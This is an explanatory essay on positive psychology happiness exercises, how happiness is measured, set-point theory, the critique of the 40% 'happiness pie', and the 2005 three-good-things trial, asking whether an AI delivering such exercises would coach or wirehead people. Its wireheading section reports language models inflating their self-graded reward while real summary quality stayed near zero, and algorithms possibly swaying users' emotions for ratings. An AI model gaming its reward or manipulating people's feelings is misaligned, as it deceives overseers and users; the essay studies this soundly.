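# Positive psychology exercises for people who are not ill: do they raise happiness, and would an AI that extends them be coaching or wireheading?

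## What happiness exercises are and what wireheading means

Positive psychology is the branch of psychology that studies what makes life go well. It includes short exercises for making people happier, many of them for people who have no mental illness. The best known takes a few minutes at bedtime. Every night for a week, a person writes down three things that went well that day and why each one happened. She might write, for example, that her brother phoned because he had remembered her job interview. Seligman, Steen and colleagues (2005), in *Positive Psychology Progress Empirical Validation of Interventions*, gave these instructions to volunteers over the internet and called the exercise "three good things in life".

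The exercise doesn't change the events of her day. Her brother would have phoned anyway. If it works, it does so by changing what she pays attention to. *Distinct associations between gratitude, self-esteem, and optimism with subjective and psychological well-being*, a paper on well-being in Japan, gives the usual explanation that the activity turns a person's attention to some part of daily life, which the person then sees and thinks about differently. A bad meeting at eleven can keep her from thinking about a good lunch at one, and the writing reminds her of it. Asking for a cause presumably helps too, because it makes her consider how the good thing came about, often through somebody's effort.

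Psychologists call an exercise like this a positive psychology intervention. Bolier, Haverman and colleagues (2013), in *Positive psychology interventions*, define the term as a training, exercise or therapy that aims mainly to raise positive feelings, thoughts or behavior rather than to reduce symptoms or disorders. They leave out physical exercise, meditation and forgiveness therapy, which may well make people happier but come from other traditions. Martinez, Vannoy and Lyubomirsky (2026), in *Self-Administered Positive Activity Interventions*, sort the exercises into those a person does alone, such as writing about a future in which everything has gone as well as it could, and those that involve other people, such as writing a letter of thanks or doing five kind acts a week. A kind act might be dropping coins into a stranger's parking meter. Trials run from a single session to about six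 weeks. The exercises cost almost nothing and carry no stigma, and people can do them without a therapist.

### A psychology for people who are well

Positive psychologists date their field to 1998, when Martin Seligman, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist known for studying pessimism and depression, became president of the American Psychological Association. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Martin Seligman’s Journey From Learned Helplessness to Learned Happiness*, he titled his first column for the association's newsletter "Building Human Strength: Psychology's Forgotten Mission". Others had worked on happiness before him, notably the humanistic psychologists Abraham Maslow and Carl Rogers, but Seligman brought an organization, money and a demand for controlled trials.

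In *Positive Psychology*, Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi argue that psychology had three missions before the Second World War: curing mental illness, making everyone's life more productive and fulfilling, and nurturing high talent. After the war, funding favored the first. Thousands of psychologists found they could earn a living treating mental illness through the Veterans Administration, the US agency that cares for former soldiers, and academics found they could get grants to study it from the new National Institute of Mental Health. By Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi's count, at least 14 disorders that had resisted treatment became curable or much more bearable as a result. But they write that the other two missions were all but forgotten.

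Seligman, in *The President’s Address by Martin Seligman*, called on psychologists to return to their mandate "to make life better for all people, not just the mentally ill". He thought the new science could be a "Manhattan Project" for the social sciences. He also argued that strengths such as optimism and courage protect people against mental illness better than any drug or technique of therapy. That is a medical argument for happiness exercises, but the mandate also covers people who would never have become ill.

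People who are not ill are harder to help than they look, because they have no symptoms to relieve. A patient with depression may be unable to sleep or concentrate and see no point in getting up. Those symptoms are the reason for treatment, and when they lift, patient and therapist both know that it has worked and can end. Someone who is not ill has no suffering to justify the effort of making them happier, and no symptom whose disappearance would show that an exercise worked. It is also unclear when to stop, since a fairly happy person could always be a bit happier. The happiness score therefore has to serve both as evidence of improvement and as a stand-in for the reason to want it.

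(In practice the line between well and ill is blurry. The people who signed up for the trial by Seligman and colleagues were, on average, mildly depressed, and the review by Bolier and colleagues takes in trials on people with various psychosocial problems. Evidence about "healthy people" often comes from groups like these.)

### How psychologists measure happiness

Psychologists mostly measure happiness by asking people about it. Subjective well-being is how good a person's life feels and seems to that person, and psychologists usually split it into life satisfaction, positive affect and negative affect.

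Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of their life. In *The Satisfaction with Life Scale*, the psychologist Ed Diener measures it with five statements, including "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the ratings are then added up, giving a total from 5 to 35.

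Affect is feeling. On a typical questionnaire, people report how cheerful, interested, upset or nervous they have felt today or over the past week. Pleasant and unpleasant feelings get separate scores because a person can have a lot of both, as a new parent might. Affect and life satisfaction can also differ. For example, someone who is miserable during a training course can still be very satisfied with where their life is heading.

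The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adds a third component, eudaimonia, in its guidelines for national statistics offices. Eudaimonia is a sense of worth, meaning and purpose. Bolier and colleagues count something close to it separately, as "psychological well-being", which includes mastery, hope and purpose. Life satisfaction is the most settled of these measures. The OECD reports that close to 90% of its members collect it in national household surveys. Countries still differ in how they ask about affect and meaning.

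People use happiness scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 5, but the OECD reports a consensus among researchers that the data are still meaningful. In a randomized trial these differences mostly cancel out, because people who tend to rate high or low end up in both groups.

Other problems, such as faulty memory, do not cancel out. Seligman and colleagues grant that individuals may be the best judges of how happy they are now, but warn that people "may not be accurate historians" of when and where they were happy in the past. They suggest supplementing questionnaires with measures of behavior, productivity and physical health. Many scales also have a ceiling too low to measure much improvement in people who are already doing well. Someone who starts at 33 out of 35 can raise their score by only two points. For this reason, Seligman's group wrote a 20-item questionnaire whose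 answers extend to very positive states. In one item, they range from being bored most of the time to being fascinated most of the time.

The main worry here is what a higher score means. Suppose the woman with the notebook goes from 24 to 27 on Diener's scale. Her life may have improved, perhaps because she rang her brother back and they now talk every week. Her life may be unchanged, but she notices more of what was already good in it. Or she may feel no different, but after listing good things for seven nights, she easily remembers plenty of them when she fills in the questionnaire. Most people would be glad of the first change and many would be glad of the second, but hardly anyone would want the third.

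### How to read a trial

Scales differ in length and wording, so researchers convert results to a common unit, the effect size, written as d (or g, which is nearly the same). It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Researchers call a d of about 0.2 small.

If scores follow a bell curve and spread equally in both groups, then at d = 0.2 about 58% of the people who did the exercise score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the exercise had no effect. On Diener's scale, assuming a standard deviation of six points, d = 0.2 is 1.2 points, or roughly one person moving from "slightly agree" to "agree" on one statement. This is a small gain, but it might still be worthwhile for an exercise that is free and takes ten minutes a day. Because d compares averages,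 the same value could mean that everyone improved a little, or that a few people improved a lot and the rest stayed the same.

An effect size depends on what the exercise is compared with. People tend to sign up for happiness studies when they are feeling low, and low moods often lift by themselves. A waitlist control accounts for this by having half the volunteers start now and the other half wait until the trial is over, so that both groups have the same time to improve on their own. But the people waiting know that they are getting nothing. They have no task to put effort into and no reason to expect a change, and some may be disappointed.

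An active control gives the comparison group a task of similar length and plausibility. Seligman and colleagues had their comparison group write about early memories every night for a week. These volunteers also felt happier at the end of the week, but a week later they had returned to their original level of happiness. If the trial had compared the three good things exercise with a waitlist and stopped after seven days, some of that brief lift would have been mistaken for an effect of the exercise. The later check also matters because, according to an influential theory, people drift back to a personal set point of happiness after good or bad events.

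Many trials make the weaker comparison. Of the 39 studies that Bolier and colleagues reviewed, 17 compared the exercise with no intervention or a waiting list, 17 used a placebo task, and five used some other active intervention. *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions* (Akhter, Kumar and Shaheen, 2026) still lists missing active controls and heavy reliance on self-report among the critical concerns about this literature.

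In a three-day experiment that Martinez and colleagues describe, some undergraduates did kind things for other people, while others only recalled kind things they had done before. Both groups gained about equally in subjective well-being, compared with students who only filled in the questionnaires. Remembering a kindness may be as good for the giver as doing one, or any pleasant assignment might have had the same effect. The experiment can't rule out the second explanation because the comparison group had no assignment.

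Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see any data, which commits them in advance to the result that counts. Without it, a trial with four questionnaires and five follow-up dates gives them twenty chances to find a difference. At the usual threshold, an exercise that does nothing has a one in twenty chance of producing a "significant" result on each comparison, so on average one of the twenty will look significant. A hopeful researcher can build a paper around that result without intending to deceive anyone.

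### Wireheading

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain would work to have the current switched on. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that the animals in such experiments pressed the button compulsively, even forgetting to eat and sleep. Wireheading, named after the wires in these experiments, means raising the signal that normally marks something good without bringing about the good thing.

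AI researchers mostly use "wireheading" for something an AI might do to itself. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximize its reward, a number that is supposed to track how well it does its task. If the program can control that number directly, it may stop doing the task. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested this by training two small language models on simple tasks. In one condition, each model's grade for its own work served as its reward. One model's reward for summarizing news articles rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. When an outside measure set the reward instead, reward and quality both reached about 0.20. If faking always earns the full reward of 1, and honest work earns at most some smaller amount r, then a program that only maximizes reward always gets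 at least 1 − r more by faking.

Wireheading has a second sense, in which the signal belongs to a person. An AI raises someone's happiness directly, without changing the life that the happiness would normally reflect. People can do this without AI, as with two examples that Everitt and colleagues mention, pleasure-inducing drugs and patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains. They also cite a hypothesis from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotions to collect more "likes". In such a case both senses apply, because an AI that earns its reward from people's ratings of how they feel can tamper with that reward by influencing those people.

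The two cases are still worth distinguishing because they go wrong in different ways. A model that gives its own bad summaries top marks has failed, and nobody would defend the marks as valuable in themselves. But many people, including some philosophers, think that feeling good is the thing worth having, not just a sign of it. On their view, an AI that made people feel better would not have faked anything. Even they would want people to actually feel better, though, and a questionnaire records only what people report.

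Happiness exercises fall somewhere in between. The woman with the notebook raises her own score by changing how she looks at her day, but the phone call and the soup were real. The students who recalled old kindnesses gained as much as those who did new ones, though only the second group helped anybody that week. Software is also well suited to delivering these exercises. Seligman's volunteers got theirs from a website, without a therapist, and software could learn which exercises raise each person's score and keep adjusting for years. Would an AI that did this help people live well, or only raise the happiness they report?

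## The happiness pie chart and the set point

If people always drift back to a personal set point, a happiness exercise can lift them for a few weeks at most. The best-known answer is a pie chart from *Pursuing Happiness* (Lyubomirsky, Sheldon and Schkade, 2005). It attributed about 50% of the differences in happiness between people to genes, about 10% to circumstances and as much as 40% to "intentional activity", meaning what people choose to do and think. Self-help writers turned the last number into a promise that anyone can control 40% of their own happiness. Nobody had measured that number, and even if it were right, it would describe differences between people, not how much of their own happiness a person can control.

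### The treadmill, the lottery and the twins

The psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell introduced the "hedonic treadmill" in 1971, by analogy with the senses. People stop noticing a smell soon after they enter a room. Brickman and Campbell suggested that feelings also respond to changes rather than levels, so a raise feels good only until it becomes the normal salary. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) write in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* that such theories assume well-being inevitably returns to its baseline, so no change in it can last. Comparison with other people makes things worse. In their example, a salary can be higher than before and still feel bad because co-workers earn more. Brickman and Campbell called pleasure, as a goal, "an ever-receding illusion", and saw no way off the treadmill except to give up evaluative judgments altogether.

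Psychologists call this fading hedonic adaptation, and it can be useful. Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) point out in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* that when constant things fade into the background, people can attend to new ones, which are more likely to need attention.

In 1978 Brickman and two colleagues tested the idea on 22 lottery winners and 29 people paralyzed in accidents. The winners were no happier than a comparison group, and the accident victims were not as unhappy as one might expect. The study became a classic, but it supports the treadmill only weakly, because the groups were small and nobody knew how happy these people had been before the win or the accident. The accident victims were also hardly back to normal. Diener and colleagues calculated from the published figures that the victims scored about 0.75 standard deviations below the comparison group. If scores follow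 a bell curve, about 77% of the comparison group were happier than the average accident victim.

In 1996, David Lykken and Auke Tellegen used twins to estimate how much genes contribute to differences in happiness. According to Lyubomirsky and colleagues' account of the study, Lykken and Tellegen measured the twins' well-being at age 20 and again at 30. A person's two scores correlated at .50, so roughly half of the variation in a single score reflects something that lasts ten years. One identical twin's score at 20 correlated with the other's score at 30 at .40, almost as high as the .50 for the same person. Dividing .40 by .50 gives .80, which Lykken and Tellegen took to be the heritability of the stable part of happiness, meaning the share of stable differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. For fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between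 people, the correlation was only .07. If the effects of genes simply added up, it should have been nearer .20, so either particular combinations of genes matter or the figure is noisy. Lykken and Tellegen remarked that trying to be happier may be as futile as trying to be taller.

### Fifty, ten and forty

Lyubomirsky and colleagues accepted much of this pessimism. They wanted to explain chronic happiness, their term for a person's typical level of happiness over some months rather than today's mood. They assumed that part of it comes from a genetic set point that is "immune to influence or control". They also thought that changing one's circumstances was a poor way to raise it, because people adapt to whatever stays constant, such as a bigger salary or Californian weather.

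That left activity, which people do in episodes and can vary, so they should tire of it more slowly than of a new car. Some activities also work directly against adaptation. For example, a husband who makes an effort to notice his wife's good qualities is less likely to take the marriage for granted.

Some evidence supported changing activities rather than circumstances. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky measured students' well-being several times over a few months and asked what had changed in their lives. Positive changes of both kinds predicted more happiness at the next measurement, but only changes in activity still predicted it at the one after that. The students had chosen their own changes, so those who took up new projects may have differed from the rest in other ways. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky later randomly assigned people to change either an activity or a circumstance, and changing an activity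 again had the larger and more lasting effect.

Lyubomirsky and colleagues arrived at the 40% by subtraction. They took 50% from genetic studies and 10% from reviews of survey research, and wrote that this "leaves as much as 40% of the variance for intentional activity". The figure became popular. A cherry pie cut 60–40 appeared on the cover of Lyubomirsky's 2007 book *The How of Happiness*, and by May 2019 the original paper had 3,086 citations on Google Scholar.

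### Why the slices do not add up

Brown and Rohrer (2019), in *Easy as (Happiness) Pie*, objected both to the subtraction and to what people concluded from it. The subtraction works only if genes, circumstances and activity are separate causes that together explain everything. Suppose a person's happiness H is a sum of contributions, in points on some scale:

H = G + C + A + E

Here G comes from genes, C from circumstances, A from intentional activity and E from everything else, including measurement error. The variance of H is the average squared distance of people's scores from the mean. If E is unrelated to the other contributions, then

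Var(H) = Var(G) + Var(C) + Var(A) + Var(E) + 2Cov(G,C) + 2Cov(G,A) + 2Cov(C,A)

A covariance is positive when two contributions tend to be high in the same people. The pie contains only the first three terms.

If a questionnaire has a reliability of .80, then 20% of the variance in its scores is measurement error, which nothing can explain. If genes still account for 50% and circumstances for 10%, this error alone reduces the share left for activity from 40% to 20% (100 − 50 − 10 − 20).

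The covariances matter because people do not choose their activities independently of their genes. Brown and Rohrer note that the inclination to exercise and the tendency to persevere both seem partly heritable. In a made-up population where G and A have a correlation of 0.3 and the other covariances are zero, the remaining 20% splits into 8% for activity on its own and 12% for genes and activity together. (The standard deviations are √50 ≈ 7.07 and √8 ≈ 2.83, and 2 × 0.3 × 7.07 × 2.83 ≈ 12.) It is unclear whether to attribute the 12% to genes or to activity. A twin study would tend to attribute it to genes, because identical twins share an inherited taste for running along with whatever happiness running brings them, so activity could matter more than its slice suggests. The formula also leaves out interactions, as when childhood stress makes only some people anxious, depending on their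 genes.

If the pie chart describes chronic happiness with the measurement error averaged out, as a defender could argue, then its genetic slice has to grow. Brown and Rohrer cite a 2017 overview by Nes and Røysamb, who put heritability at 32–41% for happiness overall, including momentary ups and downs, and at 70–80% for its stable component. Lykken and Tellegen's twin data show the same difference, with heritability of 40% for a single score and 80% for the part that lasts. Assigning 80% to genes and 10% to circumstances leaves 10% for activity.

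The 10% figure for circumstances is uncertain too. Brown and Rohrer traced it to two books about American surveys from the early 1970s. In one of them, six variables (age, family income, education, race, sex and stage of family life) explained 8% of the differences in life satisfaction in 1972 and 11% in 1973. These demographic variables leave out most of what people mean by circumstances, such as a bad back or a long commute. Brown and Rohrer reanalyzed the data from both books using 15 to 18 variables that outside judges had classed as life circumstances. The original statistical methods gave between 18% and 26%, but a more modern method gave between 2% and 18%.

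The numbers come from different populations and methods, so there is no reason they should sum to 100. Subtracting 80 and 26 from 100 would leave activity accounting for minus 6% of the differences in happiness, which is impossible.

### A share of the differences is not room to move

Even if a perfect study found that activity explains 40% of the differences in happiness between people, it wouldn't follow that anyone can change 40% of their own happiness.

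If three people score 4, 6 and 8 for happiness and each gains one point, the average rises from 6 to 7, but each person is as far from the average as before. The variance and the slices of the pie therefore stay the same, and whatever made all three people happier explains none of the differences between them.

Brown and Rohrer give the related example of an effective method that more and more people adopt. For illustration, suppose that an exercise makes anyone who does it two points happier, that other causes give happiness a variance of 3, and that people take up the exercise regardless of how happy they are.

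| People doing the exercise | Gain for each of them | Rise in the average | Share of differences due to the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 points | 0.02 points | 1% |
| 50% | 2 points | 1.00 points | 25% |
| 99% | 2 points | 1.98 points | 1% |
| 100% | 2 points | 2.00 points | 0% |

The exercise works equally well in every row. The share of the differences in happiness that it accounts for depends on how many people do it, and falls to zero when everyone does.

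The same goes for circumstances. In a survey of one country in one year, everyone lives in the same national economy, so the economy explains almost none of the differences between them. But average well-being in Greece fell from 6.3 to 4.9 on a 0-to-10 scale between 2005–2007 and 2012–2014, as the financial crisis hit. Brown and Rohrer point out that neither genes nor a collective decision to give up pleasant activities is likely to explain this drop.

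Even if activity explained a large share of the differences in happiness, that wouldn't guarantee that everyone could become happier by changing what they do. Suppose it explains 40% because some people have the time and money to hike and play jazz piano, while others assemble electronics for 14 hours a day. The factory workers couldn't simply take up those hobbies, because their circumstances mostly determine what psychologists call their intentional activity.

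Lyubomirsky and colleagues wrote in 2005 that heritability describes how people vary around an average and doesn't stop the average from rising, but they didn't apply the same caution to the activity slice. Lykken and Tellegen's comparison with height illustrates the point. Height is among the most heritable human traits, yet average height rose by several inches in many countries during the twentieth century, as children ate better and had fewer infections. An adult still can't grow taller by trying. Both facts are compatible with a heritability of 80%, so we can't tell from that number whether trying to be happier is futile.

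### The reply

Two of the pie chart's three inventors, Sheldon and Lyubomirsky, replied in *Revisiting the Sustainable Happiness Model and Pie Chart* (published in 2019, in print in 2021). They mostly agreed with the critics. They wrote that the pie chart "appears to have outlived its usefulness" and that 40% was probably too high, and they accepted that positive psychology exercises have rather small effects on average. In their defense, they correctly pointed out that they had called the percentages approximate and had written "as much as 40%", though few readers remembered this.

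Sheldon and Lyubomirsky still maintained that people can raise their happiness through what they do and keep it raised, which is the claim the pie chart was meant to support. They argued that the effects were small because becoming happier takes motivation and effort, and participants in a randomized trial are assigned an exercise that they may not want or believe in.

Their main evidence is an eight-month study from 2011. Some students signed up for a study advertised as a happiness intervention, and others for the same study advertised as "cognitive exercises". Within each group, some wrote letters of gratitude, some imagined a bright future and some just listed what they had done in the past week. Students who had signed up to become happier gained more, but only if they wrote the letters or imagined the future. Effort, as rated by independent judges, also predicted gains only in those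 two conditions. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky conclude that becoming happier takes both a "will" and a "proper way".

The listing condition does count against the simplest placebo explanation, that wanting to be happier is enough. But nobody assigned the students their motivation or effort. Those who signed up to become happier may have been readier to change anyway, and those who already felt better may have found it easier to write a good letter. Students who wanted to be happier might also have realized that listing last week's errands was unlikely to help.

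But if the exercises work only for people who want them and try hard, a failed trial can always be blamed on the participants. Testing whether they do would require a trial that recruits only keen volunteers and randomly assigns them to a happiness exercise or an equally convincing alternative.

### Do set points move?

Following the same people for many years, starting before any major life event, tests set-point theory better than the lottery study does. The German Socio-Economic Panel does this by asking a large sample of Germans every year how satisfied they are with their lives. Over 17 years, most respondents stayed near their old level, but Diener and colleagues report that 24% changed significantly between the first five years and the last five, and 9% changed by about two standard deviations or more.

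The correlations also suggest that set points are not fixed. Life satisfaction in the German panel correlated at .51 with life satisfaction two years later, .45 after four years, .41 after six and .37 after eight. If people had fixed set points and only temporary ups and downs around them, the correlation should fall at first and then level off, but it kept falling over these eight years. In an Australian panel, however, negative affect was as stable over eight years (.48) as over two (.44), while positive affect became less stable. Negative affect may therefore be closer to a fixed trait than positive affect is.

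Particular events differ a great deal:

- **Widowhood.** Life satisfaction took about eight years to recover, and even then the recovery was not quite complete.
- **Unemployment.** People who lost their jobs were less satisfied for years, even after they found new work.
- **Disability.** Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and saw very little adaptation. Those with a certified disability of 100% ended up 1.20 standard deviations below their earlier level.
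- **Marriage.** People became happier around the wedding and then returned, on average, to where they had started.

*Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* adds divorce to the events with lasting effects. Even some of the researchers who built set-point theory changed their minds. In 1989, Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing found that Australians kept returning to their own baselines after good and bad events, and for years defenders of the theory could treat something like the death of a child as a tragic exception. By 2010, in *The Set Point Theory of Well-Being Has Serious Flaws*, Headey thought there was too much contrary evidence to dismiss as exceptions. Replication Index's textbook draft, *Chapter 8* (2026), describes adaptation as the dominant view for decades but now considers the treadmill too pessimistic, because people adapt to some changes but not to all.

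This is less encouraging for happiness exercises than it sounds, because most of the clear cases are of misfortunes, such as unemployment, lowering a set point. They don't show that a gratitude list can raise one. Some gains do last, though. Jonathan Gardner and Andrew Oswald found in 2007 that Britons who had won medium-sized lottery prizes still had better mental well-being two years later. The effect of marriage also varies widely around the average. People who reacted most positively to marrying tended to remain above their old baseline many years later, while others ended up below theirs, and people who had been less satisfied beforehand were more likely to gain in the long run. Diener and colleagues suggest that less satisfied people had more to gain from a spouse's company, since happy people tend to have plenty of support already. If so, the healthy and fairly happy people for whom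 positive psychologists designed their exercises may be the hardest to make happier.

### How a gain might last

Lyubomirsky (2011) observes that people want adaptation to be fast after a loss and slow after a triumph. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky's hedonic adaptation prevention model is a theory of how to slow adaptation.

Suppose a woman moves into a nicer apartment and becomes happier. In the model, this gain can fade in two ways. The pleasant experiences the apartment brings, such as dinner parties and walks in the new neighborhood, become fewer and more predictable, so she feels less pleasure and her overall happiness falls. Variety and surprise slow this decline. Meanwhile, her aspirations rise. She gets used to two bedrooms and starts to think she ought to have three, so she enjoys the two less. Appreciation slows this rise, because someone who is still glad of the apartment is less inclined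 to want a better one.

To test the model, Sheldon and Lyubomirsky gave 488 undergraduates three questionnaires about six weeks apart. At the second, the students described the most positive change in their lives since the first. They also rated how much pleasure it gave them, how varied and surprising the experiences it led to were, how much they appreciated it and how much more they now wanted. The answers fit the model well. Students kept more of their gain in happiness if the change kept producing varied, pleasant experiences and they still appreciated it. But students who were cheerful for some other reason might also have rated their change as more varied and appreciated it more. The study also covered only about twelve weeks, far less than the eight years that widows needed.

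The positive-activity model, by Lyubomirsky and Kristin Layous, is about exercises rather than windfalls. In the model, an exercise such as writing a letter of thanks leads to more positive emotions, thoughts and behavior, and helps satisfy basic needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. These effects raise well-being by an amount that depends on the exercise, the person and how well the two fit.

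An exercise's effect may depend on how often people do it and how much they vary it. In one of Lyubomirsky's six-week trials, students did five kind acts a week. Those who did all five on one day became happier, but those who spread them out did not, perhaps because small favors spread over a week are hard to tell from ordinary politeness. In another trial, students who counted their blessings once a week became happier, but those who did so three times a week did not, perhaps because they got bored. Both trials compared the exercise with no activity, and the explanations came after the results. Still, the trials led to sensible advice, which is to make a habit of starting the activity but to vary the activity itself, as a runner might go out every morning but change the route.

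On the person's side, the model gives most weight to motivation and continued effort. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky compare high well-being to a bicycle tire that needs regular pumping. A later follow-up of students on a university happiness course fits this comparison, since only those who kept practising kept their gains. But wanting happiness too much may backfire. Boehm, Ruberton and Lyubomirsky, in *The Promise of Fostering Greater Happiness*, describe an experiment in which explicitly valuing happiness was associated with disappointment and lower well-being. Sheldon and Lyubomirsky now recommend pursuing worthwhile goals and closer relationships rather than pleasant feelings. This makes happiness exercises harder to sell, because users should be motivated to become happier but focus on something else.

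Fit is the idea that different exercises suit different people, so that an extravert might gain more from an exercise involving company. In a 2002 study that Lyubomirsky and colleagues describe, Sheldon and others taught students four strategies for pursuing their personal goals. The training had no effect on well-being overall and helped only students whose goals matched their interests and values. That could be a real effect of fit, or a pattern of the kind researchers find when they look for subgroups after the main result has failed. Researchers tried to test fit in a 2026 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many trials), but the trials were too poorly reported. So fit, the part of the model that would help a particular person choose an exercise, remains plausible but largely untested.

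In both models, a person's range of possible happiness stays the same, and the aim is to keep them near the top of it. The British philosopher David Pearce wants to move the range itself. He argues that genetic engineering could raise everyone's set point and that suffering could eventually disappear. People would still feel better on good days than on bad ones, but the whole scale would sit higher, so a bad day might feel like a good day does now. This differs from the uniform bliss of an electrode in the brain, which would leave people with no reason to do anything. Pearce takes set points more seriously than the positive psychologists do. If genes fix the level to which people return, changing the genes should produce a gain that doesn't fade. But we can't tell from a heritability of 80% which genes to change or what else they do. Some of them may raise happiness only by making people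 sociable or persistent, in which case an engineer would be changing people's characters, and the added happiness would come from their friends and work.

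## The 2005 internet trial of three good things and signature strengths

Seligman and colleagues knew the research on set points, and before their 2005 trial they considered the possibility that no exercise makes people lastingly happier. They ran the trial anyway because of testimonials. They had collected at least 100 proposed methods, from the Buddha to the self-improvement industry of the 1990s, and had written standard instructions for about 40 of them. When they taught these to students and to mental health professionals on a telephone course, they repeatedly heard the word "life-changing". But people on a course have a teacher who believes in the method, so Seligman's group tested five exercises against a placebo, with no teacher.

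### Six exercises, one week

The website for Seligman's 2002 book *Authentic Happiness* offered free questionnaires and drew about 300 new registrants a day. His team added a link called "Happiness Exercises" and enrolled 577 adults in about a month. Most were middle-aged, about three quarters put their income at average or above, and only 4% had no education or training after high school. The team warned participants that their exercise might not make them happier and might be a placebo. It didn't pay them, but it entered those who completed the follow-ups in a lottery with a top prize of $500.

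Everyone first filled in a 20-item happiness questionnaire written by Seligman's group and a standard 20-item depression scale, the CES-D. CES-D scores run from 0 to 60, and 16 or more is the usual warning sign of depression. Each person randomly received one of six exercises to do for a week. They answered both questionnaires again at the end of that week, and then one week, one month, three months and six months later.

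| Exercise | Instructions for the week | Number in the analysis | Gain in happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude visit | Write a letter to someone who was especially kind to you and whom you never properly thanked, and deliver it in person | 80 | The largest in the trial; still there at one month, gone by three |
| Three good things | Every night, write down three things that went well and what caused each | 59 | Appeared at one month and lasted to six |
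| Using signature strengths in a new way | Take a questionnaire about your strengths, then use one of your top five in a new way every day | 66 | Appeared at one month and lasted to six |
| Identifying signature strengths | Take the same questionnaire, note your top five strengths and use them more often | 68 | Only at the end of the week |
| You at your best | Write about a time when you were at your best, then reread the story every day and think about the strengths in it | 68 | Only at the end of the week |
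| Early memories (placebo) | Every night, write about early memories | 70 | Only at the end of the week |

The group sizes, taken from White, Uttl and Holder (2019), *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions*, are modest, which will matter for small-study bias. The results for depression were much the same as those for happiness.

People were asked to do the two exercises with lasting effects for a week, and the benefit showed up a month later. Seligman and colleagues attribute this to people continuing the exercises. Nobody had told them to go on, but most said they were still doing their exercise, and those who kept it up were the happiest. Seligman's group think that both exercises are fun and get easier with practice, so people keep them up without effort, unlike a diet, which few people maintain.

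That may be right, but participants chose for themselves whether to continue. If the people whom writing made happier kept going and the rest stopped, those who continued would be happier even if the extra months of writing did nothing.

### Who stayed, and who signed up

Of the 577 volunteers, 411 (71%) answered all five follow-ups, and the analysis includes only them. The 166 who dropped out had started about as happy and as depressed as the rest, and dropout rates were similar across the exercises. The exercises may still have worked differently for those who left, which starting scores don't measure. Bolier and colleagues gave the trial four out of six points for quality, above the field's average of 2.56. It lost one point for analyzing only the people who finished and another for not showing that the researchers couldn't foresee which exercise the next volunteer would get.

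The volunteers had also come to the website looking for happiness, and they presumably trusted it. Seligman and colleagues concede that doing something a professional has assigned, and expecting it to help, may be enough to make people feel better for a while. They defend their choice of sample by arguing that such exercises are meant for people who want to be happier.

These people were, on average, mildly depressed, but that average may combine two very different groups. Sanders (2019), in *Understanding Long-Term Trajectories in Web-Based Happiness Interventions*, followed up a similar trial, which had recruited 912 people partly through an advertisement in Seligman's book. An earlier analysis had split those volunteers into two nearly equal groups. One averaged 26.7 on the depression scale, far above the warning level of 16, and the other averaged 7.9. The overall average, about 17, describes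 neither group. If Seligman's volunteers were a similar mixture, half of them may have been fine and the other half in real distress.

Sanders then looked at how individuals changed over three months. Of the 276 people in this analysis, 43% started out happy and stayed at about the same level. Another 27% improved and stayed improved, 13% improved and then slipped back, and the rest followed other paths. People with symptoms of depression were less likely to be in the steady, happy group, and distressed people were more likely to keep a gain if they continued to practice. So the lasting gains seem to have gone largely to people who had been unhappy. The trial had 13 exercises, and Sanders found no evidence that the benefits of any one lasted longer than those of the others. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 trial, where the benefits of some exercises lasted six months and those of others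 faded in a week.

### Twenty-four strengths

The strengths exercises rest on a much more elaborate theory than three good things does. In 2004 Seligman and Christopher Peterson published a classification of good character, which they hoped would do for well-being what psychiatry's diagnostic manual does for mental disorders. It groups 24 strengths under six virtues that nearly every culture endorses.

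| Virtue | Strengths |
|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | Creativity, curiosity, open-mindedness, love of learning, perspective |
| Courage | Authenticity, bravery, persistence, zest |
| Humanity | Kindness, love, social intelligence |
| Justice | Fairness, leadership, teamwork |
| Temperance | Forgiveness, modesty, prudence, self-regulation |
| Transcendence | Appreciation of beauty and excellence, gratitude, hope, humor, religiousness |

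Peterson and Seligman listed criteria for what counts as a strength. For instance, people must value it for its own sake and not only for what it gets them, and one person having it must not make others look worse. It must also be fairly stable, so that a questionnaire can measure it.

That questionnaire, the Values in Action Inventory of Strengths, ranks the 24 strengths for each person, and the top five are that person's signature strengths. The ranking compares a person's strengths only with one another, so even someone who scores low on all of them has a top five. It also depends on what people are willing to say about themselves, and a modest person might hesitate to claim modesty. In 40 countries, the strengths that people most often called typical of themselves included kindness, fairness and authenticity, while prudence, self-regulation and modesty came near the bottom.

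Using a signature strength may make people happier partly because they already like using their strengths and need no outside reward for it. The instruction to use the strength in a new way every day adds variety, which ought to slow hedonic adaptation. A woman whose top strength is curiosity might ask a colleague about his first job on Monday and walk home through unfamiliar streets on Tuesday. Gander, Proyer and colleagues (2012), in *Strength-Based Positive Interventions*, add that strengths can improve a person's circumstances. Someone who acts lovingly may end up with steadier relationships, which make stress easier to bear. If so, this exercise differs from writing down three good things at bedtime because it changes what happens during the week as well as what the person notices.

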